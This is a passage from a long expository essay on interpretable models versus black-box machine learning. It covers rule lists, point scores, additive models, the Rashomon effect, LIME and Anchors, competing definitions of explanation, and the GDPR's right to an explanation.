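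Interpretable models also take more work. Finding the most accurate model that fits on a page is usually computationally harder than finding an accurate model of any size, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical point score by hand. Many organisations have no staff with the right training. Rudin considers the extra time minor compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes setting, which is plausible for a national bail system but less obvious for a small clinic.

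The last reason is a belief that black boxes find subtle patterns that simpler models miss. Rudin answers that an interpretable model might find the same patterns if its designer makes it flexible enough. Rudin and Carlson (2019) go further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, claiming that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even to replace a deep neural network.

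### Two rules for high-stakes models

Rudin proposes two possible rules for governments. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Selling such a black box could then count as false advertising. To keep developers interested, a government or foundation could pay a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. She expects the rule to stop companies from selling secret models that predict rearrest, and possibly those that predict credit risk. But she warns that applying it too widely could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would benefit society.

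A ban on black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well would have to define "equally well". Suppose a black box is right in 84.0% of 1,000 test cases and a point score in 83.6%, and the two give different answers in 100 cases. Chance alone would typically move the gap between them by about one percentage point, so the test cannot show which is more accurate. A regulator would have to decide how large a test to require and how much accuracy to give up for a readable model, and the answer might differ between a cancer test and a credit score. The ban would also depend on someone having looked hard enough for an interpretable model, and a company that sells black boxes has little reason to look.

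The weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin hopes this would make organisations try such methods seriously, because critics could expose a careless attempt. But critics could do so only with access to the data or an independent test. Rudin herself complains that researchers often tune competing methods poorly, which makes their own look better, and a company would have the same temptation.

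Even so, the reporting rule has a large advantage over the ban, because people can support it without accepting Rudin's whole argument. Someone who agrees with London that accuracy comes first would also want to know how much accuracy a hospital gains by using a model its doctors cannot interpret.

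## Do interpretable models give up accuracy?

Replacing a black box with a model people can read does little harm if the two predict equally well, but a less accurate model could lead to missed diagnoses or bad loans. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She criticizes, for example, a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no numbers.

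Her claim is mainly about data with meaningful features. For images, she accepts that deep neural networks have a large advantage over other methods, but thinks designers can make them partly interpretable without losing accuracy. She also objects to comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network, because interpretable methods have improved too.

### Rule lists

Older algorithms build decision trees and rule lists greedily, adding one useful condition at a time and pruning afterwards. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions when five would be just as accurate. Newer algorithms look for the model that minimises

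share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

For a rule list, the size is the number of rules, and λ is the accuracy one would give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the training cases to be worth adding. Here is an invented example with 1,000 past loans:

| Rules | Mistakes | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
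| 3 | 300 | 0.330 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 292 | 0.332 | 0.296 |
| 5 | 284 | 0.334 | 0.289 |

With λ = 0.01 the three-rule list wins, and with λ = 0.001 the five-rule list does.

CORELS, which produced the three-rule list for rearrest described earlier, minimises this total and proves that no other rule list has a lower one. It can't try every list, because there are about 63 billion billion ways to choose ten of 100 possible conditions and put them in order.

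CORELS can discard most lists without examining them, because later rules apply only to people to whom no earlier rule applied, and so can't correct the earlier rules' mistakes. Suppose it has already found a list with a total of 0.33. If two rules misclassify 320 of 1,000 people, every list that begins with them has a total of at least 0.34 (0.32 for the errors plus 0.02 for the two rules), so CORELS can skip all those lists. It also uses symmetries, for example between lists that begin with the same rules in a different order. On the rearrest data from Broward County, Florida, the search and the proof together took less than a minute.

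The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions that the analyst supplied. If the analyst groups ages into 18–20 and 21–23, CORELS can't use 22 as a cutoff, even if it would be better. An optimal list can also still do badly on new people. But if the optimal list is inaccurate on the training data, the analyst knows that the search didn't cause the problem, and that the list needs more rules, better conditions or a different form.

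### Point scores and additive models

RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, builds point scores by giving each feature a whole number of points from −10 to 10. It chooses the points that minimise the logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most, plus a penalty λ for each feature with non-zero points. With ten features, there are about 17 trillion possible scores.

Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is much easier but tends to be less accurate. For example, if three features each have a weight of 0.4, all three weights round to zero, even though having all three features multiplies a person's odds by 3.3.

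One RiskSLIM score predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Someone released at 45 with no prior arrests gets −1 point, which means a predicted risk of 11.9%. A 30-year-old with no prior arrests gets 0 points (26.9%), and a 20-year-old gets 1 point (50.0%). The score is easy to calculate but coarse, since no point total corresponds to a risk between 26.9% and 50.0%.

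A generalised additive model is more flexible. It adds up one curve per feature:

*f*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *b*

In an additive model, the curve for income might fall steeply up to $40,000 and then level off, which a linear model can't represent. People can inspect each curve separately, because the effect of income is the same whatever the other features are. Some point scores are simple additive models. Rudin and Carlson's example is ATRIA, which scores stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). It uses age in a non-linear way and has no term that combines two features.

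Additive models are readable because each feature has its own separate effect, but this also means they can't capture interactions between features. In the "not bad" example, the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present. If all four versions of the review count equally, the best additive model is off by 0.225 on each. Newer additive models could solve this problem by adding terms for pairs of features, but 20 features form 190 pairs, and few people could keep track of dozens of pair terms. So even if black boxes have no advantage over the best additive model, that model may be more accurate than a rule list that fits on a card.

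### Rearrest and credit

According to Rudin, the three-rule list wrongly predicts arrests in Broward County about as often as COMPAS does, and it fails to predict arrests about as often too. On this evidence, COMPAS's longer form and secret formula would not make a court's predictions there more accurate.

The list had an advantage because CORELS learned it from Broward County records, while experts designed COMPAS from surveys. The comparison also doesn't show how well a complicated model trained on the same records would do. On that question, Rudin cites other research in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted rearrest with about equal accuracy, for many definitions of rearrest and types of crime.

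In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on these data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes what appears to be the same dataset. A single decision tree was right about 72% of the time, which was comparable to the best neural networks and boosted trees.

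*The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025), by contrast, describes lenders as facing a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, because random forests and boosted trees predict default better than logistic regression does. The two views are compatible because logistic regression fits only straight-line effects, so boosted trees could beat it while only matching an additive model that fits curves. A lender who finds that boosted trees outperform its old scorecard should therefore try a more flexible interpretable model before giving up on interpretability.

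Rudin also argues that reading a model can help make the final system more accurate. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts from the 1890s and free-text repair tickets. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading the models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessing it. Their most accurate models used only a few meaningful features. A benchmark with a fixed dataset cannot measure this benefit. Developers could get some of the same benefit by using LIME to find errors in the data.

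### When the records reward a mistake

Accuracy on past records can be the wrong thing to compare. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on pneumonia records, and it wrongly learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. The mistake came to light because anyone could see that the model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma.

In the earlier invented example, asthmatic patients had a 5% risk of dying with intensive care and 20% without it, compared with 10% for other patients. If asthmatic patients are otherwise like the rest, an additive model of the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of dying) would contain a term of about −0.75 for asthma, which roughly halves the odds. A doctor who noticed the term could ask the developers to change it. Setting it to zero would raise these patients' predicted risk to 10%, which is still too low for deciding who can safely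 go home. The right value for that purpose is about +0.81, but the developers couldn't estimate it from the records, because nearly all of these patients received intensive care.

Either change would make the model less accurate on the hospital's records. A black box that had learned the false lesson would therefore score higher than the corrected additive model on those records, although it would be more dangerous to use.

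Reading the terms doesn't guarantee that someone will find such a fault. If the records also list asthma medication, the model might attach the lower risk to the medication instead, and a doctor might not realise why.

### How often do black boxes win?

Single cases can't show what is typical, so researchers also compare methods on many datasets. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, using 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This means a model doesn't have to be a black box to be accurate, though a black box could still be more accurate on some datasets. The number of runs makes the tuning fair,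 but the conclusion about tabular data in general still depends on only 20 datasets.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found no consistent advantage for either kind of model on the most frequently reported measures. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, though their lead shrank over time. Their advantage on larger datasets makes sense because a flexible model needs many examples to distinguish a real interaction from a coincidence. The review is weaker evidence about boosted trees, which are often the strongest competitors on tabular data.

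Choosing the right interpretable model is itself difficult. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting a number, such as a price, the best methods were usually the explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For choosing between two categories, as in bail and most lending decisions, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best.

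A bank would therefore have to try several interpretable methods before it could claim that none matches its black box. This takes time, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed for very compact models take significantly longer to train. They did not test black boxes, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy the best interpretable method gives up.

The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that have already learned from many tables. Given a new table's past records along with the new cases, they can make predictions without the usual training. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that its largest model ranked first on eight benchmarks without tuning for individual datasets. It won more comparisons than it lost against TabPFN-3.5, another strong tabular foundation model.

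Six of the eight benchmarks rank models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, which depends on how often one model beats another rather than by how much. A model with 80.1% accuracy on every dataset would therefore get a far higher rating than one with 80.0%. On all six, the confidence interval for Kumo's rating overlapped the interval for its closest outside competitor. These results are good evidence that foundation models are among the most accurate methods for tables, but not that an additive model would make noticeably worse decisions.

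### How much accuracy is worth having?

Suppose a black box makes the right decision in 84.5% of cases and an additive model in 84.0%. For a bank with 10,000 applicants a year, the difference is 50 decisions a year. If a wrong decision costs the bank $4,000 on average, the black box saves it $200,000 a year. An individual applicant would hardly notice the difference, since her chance of a wrong decision is 15.5% with the black box and 16.0% with the additive model. She might well accept an extra half a percentage point of risk in exchange for reasons she can check.

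In a cancer test for 10,000 people, the same gap could mean 50 more missed tumours or 50 more unnecessary biopsies. Doctors would reject a readable model much sooner for missing tumours than for causing unnecessary biopsies, so overall accuracy isn't enough to choose between two models.

A gap in accuracy measured during testing may also disappear in use. Rudin points out that changing an algorithm's settings often affects accuracy more than switching to another algorithm does. A half-point lead could therefore mean only that someone tuned the black box more carefully. The lead could also vanish when the model is used on different applicants.

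*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each increase in complexity adds, with additive models as an intermediate step. This lets an organisation see what it would gain from a black box before it commits to one. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says to expect a real gain when the pattern in the data is complicated, the data cover a wide range of values, and there are enough data to learn the pattern.

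### Why might a simple model be just as accurate?

Rudin argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones because most datasets permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

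Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this idea into mathematics. They define the Rashomon set of a class of models *F* as

{ *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error in *F* + θ }

where the error is measured on the training data and θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the bank's best model is wrong on 25% of past loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 26%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

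A large Rashomon set contains simple models if a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error and every good complex model has a simple one close to it. For example, if a point score gives a different answer from the bank's best model on at most 1% of past loans, its error can't exceed 26%, so it is in the set. But if even the closest point score differs on 10% of the loans, its error could be as high as 35%, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the set contains a simple model. A larger set can contain more good models that are far apart, and each of them has a simple model nearby.

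The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which is close to the claim Rudin wants to establish. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check for the methods and datasets people use in practice.

They also prove a version in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 simple models almost certainly includes a good one. But in their experiments, even the "large" Rashomon ratios were about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent, so a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ models. They call the random sample artificial, and with ratios this small it can't support the argument by itself. The argument also needs simple models to be much better than random ones at approximating good complex models.

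Semenova and colleagues therefore looked for evidence in 38 real datasets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees up to seven questions deep, then trained five standard kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees. Where the ratio was large, all five had similar accuracy, within about five percentage points. This fits the theory, but five points is a wide margin, which at the bank would mean up to 500 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants.

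Based on this result, an analyst can run several standard algorithms as an easy test. If they all do about equally well, it is probably worth taking the extra time to look for an interpretable model, but the search is less promising if the complex ones are clearly ahead.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why the ratio is often large for data on lending, health care and criminal justice. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that aren't in the bank's records, such as a later illness. A very flexible model will fit some of these chance outcomes as if they were patterns. Analysts who test their models on new data will therefore choose simpler types of model, and within those types a larger share of models comes close to the best accuracy possible for the type.

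Even where the argument works, it proves only that a good simple model exists. Finding it may take too much computation. A mathematically simple model may also be unreadable, as when a formula has only three terms but no loan officer knows what they mean.

Equally accurate models can also produce very different results for individuals. If two models are each wrong about 280 of 1,000 applicants, they could disagree about up to 560 of them. Rudin considers this variety an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But a rejected applicant whom the other model would have accepted has reason to ask why the bank chose this one.

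*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) notes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker when the data contain little noise. This is often the case when recognising objects in photographs, since people usually agree on whether a photograph shows a bird or a guitar. Whether a borrower will repay, however, is uncertain even with a complete file.

### Prototype networks for images

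A short rule list about single pixels would be useless. Rudin and her colleagues instead tried to imitate how experts explain what they see, by pointing to parts of a picture. Their prototype network, ProtoPNet, takes an ordinary image-recognition network and adds a layer that works as follows:

1. During training, the layer selects parts of training images as prototypes for each category, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow.
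2. For a new photograph, it finds the part most similar to each prototype and gives the match a similarity score.
3. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each category. The category with the highest total wins.

Suppose a photograph matches the prototypes for a clay-coloured sparrow's head and throat with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and matches the prototypes for another sparrow species with scores of 0.7 and 0.4. If all weights are 1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.1, so the network classifies the bird as a clay-coloured sparrow.

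Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the same networks without the prototype layer. This comparison does not show that they match the best image classifier available. She adds that prototype networks are harder to train.

Critics object that people may misinterpret a prototype. Anyone can add 0.9 and 0.8, but the network that produces the 0.9 is still a black box. A birdwatcher who sees two matching heads may assume that the network compared the shape of the beaks, even though it compared the colour of the background.

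To test whether a prototype network's score depends on the background, a developer could change the background, leave the bird alone and see whether the score falls. That would be a post hoc explanation, produced by altering the input much as LIME does. Rudin describes interpretability as a spectrum, from models whose features people can understand together to models with only light constraints on their form. A three-rule list is near the first end, and a prototype network is much closer to the second. The evidence that a model can be fully readable with little loss of accuracy comes from tabular data, and prototype networks do not yet extend that evidence to images.

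## What does "explainable" mean?

Defenders and critics of prototype networks agree that these networks compute a weighted sum of learned similarity scores. They disagree about whether a network is interpretable if people can understand the sum but not the scores. This disagreement might disappear if both sides defined "interpretable". Other disagreements about LIME, Anchors and interpretable models would remain whatever words people used.

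### What people want from interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, looked at how researchers used the word "interpretability" and concluded that it has no agreed meaning. Many papers called a model interpretable without defining the term. What they shared was a worry that a model could do well on test data and still fail to give people what they needed. Lipton found five such needs, which a bank might express as follows:

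| Aim | Question about the bank's model |
|---|---|
| Trust | Can a loan officer leave routine applications to the model? |
| Causality | Would paying off debts make someone more likely to repay the next loan? |
| Transfer | Will the model still work in a recession? |
| Informativeness | What should the loan officer look at before she decides? |
| Fairness | Does the model treat men and women with the same record alike? |

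Even "trust" has several meanings. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, good test results are enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means willingness to hand over control, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong. A model that makes mistakes only where people would make them too is safer to leave unsupervised than an equally accurate model that makes mistakes people would avoid.

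The aims can also conflict, because borrowers who understand a score can game it. Lipton notes that FICO advises people on how to improve their scores. For example, a borrower can lower her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton separates post hoc explanation from transparency, and gives transparency three senses:

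- A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution.

This example compares two invented loan models. One is a linear model with 1,000 features. The other is a neural network with three inputs (income, debts and missed payments) and two hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results to a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the two units' outputs plus another constant.

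| | Linear model, 1,000 features | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable? | No: 2,000 steps, or nearly three hours at five seconds per step | Yes: 18 steps, or a minute and a half |
| Decomposable? | Only if all 1,000 features are meaningful | Partly: the inputs are meaningful, but the hidden units may not be |
| Algorithmically transparent? | Yes | No |

Neither linear models nor deep networks are simply "more interpretable" than the other. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily processed features to compete with deep networks, which makes the linear models less decomposable. Weights can also be misleading even when the features are meaningful. In his example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. With 1,000 features, it is hard to tell which weights depend on which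 other features are in the model.

Whether a model is simulatable can also depend on who is reading it. A decision tree ten questions deep can contain up to 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten of them. A loan applicant could follow her own path through the tree, while an auditor would have to read all of it.

Ten years after Lipton's paper, Billa and colleagues still call interpretability ill-defined and use his three senses to sort the models in their comparison. For example, they limited the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

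Human decision-makers are not transparent in any of these senses. They explain themselves after the fact, and not always honestly. Lipton points to admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" disguised racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who design explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

### One refusal, three correct answers

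"Explanation" is ambiguous as well, because it can be about the model, one prediction or the world. The bank's point score from the beginning gives the applicant two points and a 26.9% risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. Suppose she has no savings. If she asks why the bank refused her, there are at least three correct answers:

- About the model: "The score adds points for missed payments, high debts and a short credit history, and subtracts one for a high income. We refuse anyone with two points or more."
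- About the prediction: "You got two points for your missed payments and none for anything else."
- About the world: "You have no savings, so one late pay cheque is enough to make you miss a payment."

The bank can read the first two answers off the score, but not the third, because the score doesn't include savings. Rudin likewise distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works.

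To see what LIME and Anchors would add, suppose that 20% of applicants have two or more missed payments, 40% have high debts, 30% have a short credit history and 10% earn more than $80,000, all independently. If LIME treats each line of the score as a yes-or-no feature and gives all copies equal proximity weights, it returns this list for her:

| Her feature | LIME weight |
|---|---|
| Two or more missed payments | +0.31 |
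| Debts at most 40% of income | −0.12 |
| Credit history of at least four years | −0.12 |
| Income at most $80,000 | +0.09 |

The anchor is "two or more missed payments", which leads to a refusal for 95.8% of the copies that satisfy it.

Both methods find the feature that caused the loan refusal. But LIME's weight of 0.31 is larger than her predicted risk of 0.269. With one missed payment her risk would have been 4.7%, so the second one added 22 percentage points, not 31. LIME's figure is higher because it is an average over copies, many of which also have high debts or a short credit history, and two extra points raise the risk more for those. LIME's weight correctly describes the model's average behaviour, but not how much her missed payments added to her own risk. The anchor gives no amounts, but it comes closer to explaining her refusal. Neither method shows anything about her savings.

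### A design constraint or a test result?

Rudin thinks there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability, because its meaning depends on the field. An interpretable model is usually one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what experts know about the subject. For loans, they might require that the predicted risk never fall when the number of missed payments rises.

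This definition also covers models that people can't work through by hand. A sum of 400 trees that obeys the rule about missed payments is lightly constrained, so it is on Rudin's spectrum even though nobody could simulate it. Her arguments about contesting a decision or checking a score depend on models nearer the transparent end. Her term "summary of predictions" fits an anchor as well as LIME's weights, because an anchor's precision is a share of predictions.

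Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They complain that researchers often declare a type of model interpretable and then look for the best model of that type, relying on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". This gives no way to compare, say, a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. They propose three levels of testing:

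1. People do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
2. People do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output.
3. Researchers measure a substitute, such as the number of rules, without involving people.

Evaluation at the third level is easy to carry out, but it is convincing only if earlier experiments have shown that the substitute matters to people. Much of the work on LIME and Anchors is at this level, including the tests with simulated users. Hase and Bansal's experiment is at the second level.

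By this standard, whether a LIME list explains anything depends on the task. In that experiment, it helped with income records but not clearly with film reviews. Readable models can also fail this kind of test, as the linear model with eight visible coefficients did in the apartment experiments.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think only some systems need to be interpretable. A program that sorts letters by postcode doesn't, because its mistakes are minor or people have studied it well enough. Interpretability is needed when developers can't fully state what they want. A bank may want a fair model, for example, but be unable to list every way a model could be unfair. This incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is.

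### Useful explanations can be false

Jacovi and Goldberg object to using how well people perform with an explanation as evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve. But the highlights would be a false account of how the model reached its answers.

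Asking people to rate explanations doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness that use neither human ratings nor the correct answers to the task. One such test deletes the features an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. Another keeps only those features and checks whether the output stays the same. An anchor's precision resembles the second test.

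They also want to measure faithfulness by degree, which may differ between models, tasks or groups of similar inputs. LIME's list for the applicant is faithful about which features matter and in which direction, but not about how much each one mattered in her case.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes up this graded view and adds the condition that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. One should be able to use the explanation to predict how the model will respond to a change, then make the change and see whether the prediction was wrong. Otherwise almost anything could count as an explanation.

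An anchor meets this condition easily, because anyone who can run the model can draw new copies and count how many keep the prediction. LIME's complete linear model does too, since it gives a number for every copy. But users often see only a list of weights without the constant, or a few highlighted words without any weights. Neither predicts a particular output, so a user can't refute it this way.

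### Why this rather than that?

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He found that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. In one of his examples, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not to why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action equally well.

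The bank's applicant can ask about her refusal with different foils. If she asks why the bank refused her instead of accepting her, the natural answer is her missed payments. Now suppose her sister also missed two payments and has the same debts and credit history, but earns $85,000. The sister gets one point, so the bank accepts her. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her but accepted her sister, the correct answer is the difference in their incomes, because both sisters missed the same number of payments.

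LIME returns the same list in either case, with income last. The anchor is worse, since the rule "two or more missed payments" also applies to the sister and predicts that the bank will refuse her.

Miller found that people also expect explanations to be selective and to fit what the listener already knows. LIME is selective, because it keeps only *K* features, but it chooses them by the size of their weights rather than by what puzzles the listener. Miller would call its output causal attribution, which is at most the raw material for an explanation. He also warns that statistics alone rarely satisfy people. An applicant told that 95.8% of similar copies were refused would probably still ask why.

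An explanation that fits its listener isn't necessarily true. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes the correct answer to a question from a good answer for a particular audience. It prefers the second for AI, because an explanation that users can't follow is pointless, but admits that this standard must not become subjective. Miller points out that the person explaining may want to persuade while the listener wants to understand. A bank, for example, may want a refused applicant to stop complaining, so we still need Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for faithfulness alongside Miller's.

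Counterfactual explanations seem closest to what Miller describes. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats them as contrastive because they identify changes that would have led to another outcome. Páez (2020) disagrees in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. "We refused you rather than accepting you because you missed two payments" states a fact about the refusal. "We would have accepted you if you earned more than $80,000" answers a different question, which is what would have changed the result. Both statements are true of the applicant, so the dispute is mostly about words, but it has a practical side because a bank that gives the second statement as its reason hides the fact that the applicant's missed payments earned her the points.

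### Understanding in place of explanation

Páez thinks most of what the field calls explanations should not be called that. In the philosophy of science, an explanation traditionally has to be true, and he thinks this is usually impossible for black boxes. If anything that makes a model easier to understand counts as an explanation, the word loses its meaning. He therefore proposes understanding as the goal, since people can gain it from things that are not literally true. A subway map gets the distances wrong, but passengers understand the network from it as long as the lines, stations and connections are right.

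This resembles Fleisher's defence of LIME, but Páez is less favourable to the method. LIME changes the input and records the output without examining the computation in between. Páez says this supports only weak generalisations, and that real understanding of a decision requires some grasp of the model as a whole. With the point score, for example, someone who tries incomes of $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 finds that the risk stays the same and may conclude that income is irrelevant. The formula shows that income matters above $80,000.

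Páez therefore prefers surrogates that imitate the black box over a wider range of inputs, as long as users know where the surrogates are reliable. But these surrogates can still mislead: one that used years in the job would give a broad and orderly but false picture of the bank's secret model. Some questions also do not require understanding the model. For example, users can find out what it would output for an income of $85,000 by running it.

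Some falsehoods prevent understanding. Páez discusses a homeowner who believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring, and so doesn't understand the fire. Páez also discusses an engineer who understands why a bridge collapsed despite using Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to work it out. LIME makes the engineer's kind of error when it replaces a gentle curve with a straight line, and the homeowner's kind when it credits a prediction to a feature that played no part in it.

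### Doing without the word

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2019), arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as preventing discrimination. She thinks they should state that goal and look for the best way to achieve it. To find out whether a bank's model refuses more women than men who are equally likely to repay, an auditor can compare decisions and repayments without interpreting the model. On this view, LIME's weights should be judged by whether they help with a stated purpose, not by whether they count as an explanation.

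Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar approach in medicine. He considers opacity a problem only to the extent that it may keep models from working on new patients or keep doctors from making good decisions with the models.

Krishnan's advice works well when people know what they are worried about. The best reply to it is Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incompleteness. Nobody would test a wolf classifier for reliance on snow without first suspecting it, and an explanation can raise that suspicion. An applicant who wants to dispute a refusal also needs the reason itself, rather than some other measurement, to know what to dispute.

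Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, keep the methods but give up most of the ambitions attached to the word "explainable". They treat an explanation as a statistic. Just as the average income of a town reduces thousands of incomes to one number, an explanation reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers, *F*(*f*, *D*, *x*), where *f* is the model, *D* a distribution of inputs and *x* the input in question. LIME and SHAP fit this definition, and so do error rates and measures of fairness. Meeting the definition doesn't make the numbers faithful or useful, so someone has to show that separately.

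Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. They think anchors and counterfactuals have interpretations. An anchor expresses the idea that similar cases should get the same label, and it clearly applies only to inputs that satisfy the rule. Feature attributions are supposed to capture which features are important, but different methods give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

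That argument doesn't show that any single attribution method lacks a clear meaning, since the mean and the median of a town's incomes also differ and each is clear. LIME's weights are also definite quantities, though users often mistake them for something else. Anchors are less clear than they seem, because what counts as "similar" depends on how the software makes its copies.

Bordt and colleagues advise asking which questions one can answer with a model instead of whether it is interpretable. A bank can tell from the curves of an additive model how a prediction would change if an applicant's income rose. The curves alone don't show whether the model would disadvantage a minority in use, since that also depends on who applies, so the bank needs a fairness measure as well. Bordt and colleagues also think that most explanations will mainly help experts, because even scientists often misread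 simpler statistics such as *p*-values.

They reject the idea that a program's explanations should resemble the ones people give for their own behaviour, and call the similarity superficial. Miller's proposal depends on taking that similarity seriously. The two views may suit different users. A developer can learn to read LIME's weights as differences between averages, but a bank can't expect every applicant it refuses to do the same.

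### What definitions cannot settle

Even if everyone agreed to call LIME's weights a summary of predictions, to say which sense of transparency they meant, and to name the question each method answers, they could still disagree about how faithful an account has to be. Jacovi and Goldberg want a standard for "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice" but leave others to formulate it. The standard would have to work for models that nobody can read, where no correct account is known for comparison.

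They could also disagree about how many of a model's faults people can name in advance. If a bank can list them all, Krishnan is right that it can test for each one directly. If it can't, it has a reason to look inside the model or to use explanations to search for faults. The answer may differ between loans, where lenders have decades of experience, and a new kind of medical scan.

The last disagreement is about values. Lipton warns that choosing a transparent model may win doctors' trust now but hold back better health care later, and that a demand for transparency can be mere prejudice against new methods. A hospital or a bank cannot work out from any definition of "explainable" how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can read.

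## Would a LIME or Anchors explanation satisfy the law?

When a law requires a bank to explain a refusal, the law determines what counts as an explanation. The main laws on automated decisions don't mention LIME or Anchors, so a bank has to compare what these methods produce with what each law requires.

The applicant refused under the point score is a good test case because the score shows the real reason for the refusal. Her two missed payments put her risk at 26.9%, above the bank's limit of 20%. LIME gave those payments a weight of +0.31 and her income +0.09, and her anchor was "two or more missed payments".

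### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can contest the result, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

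Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people do have this right.

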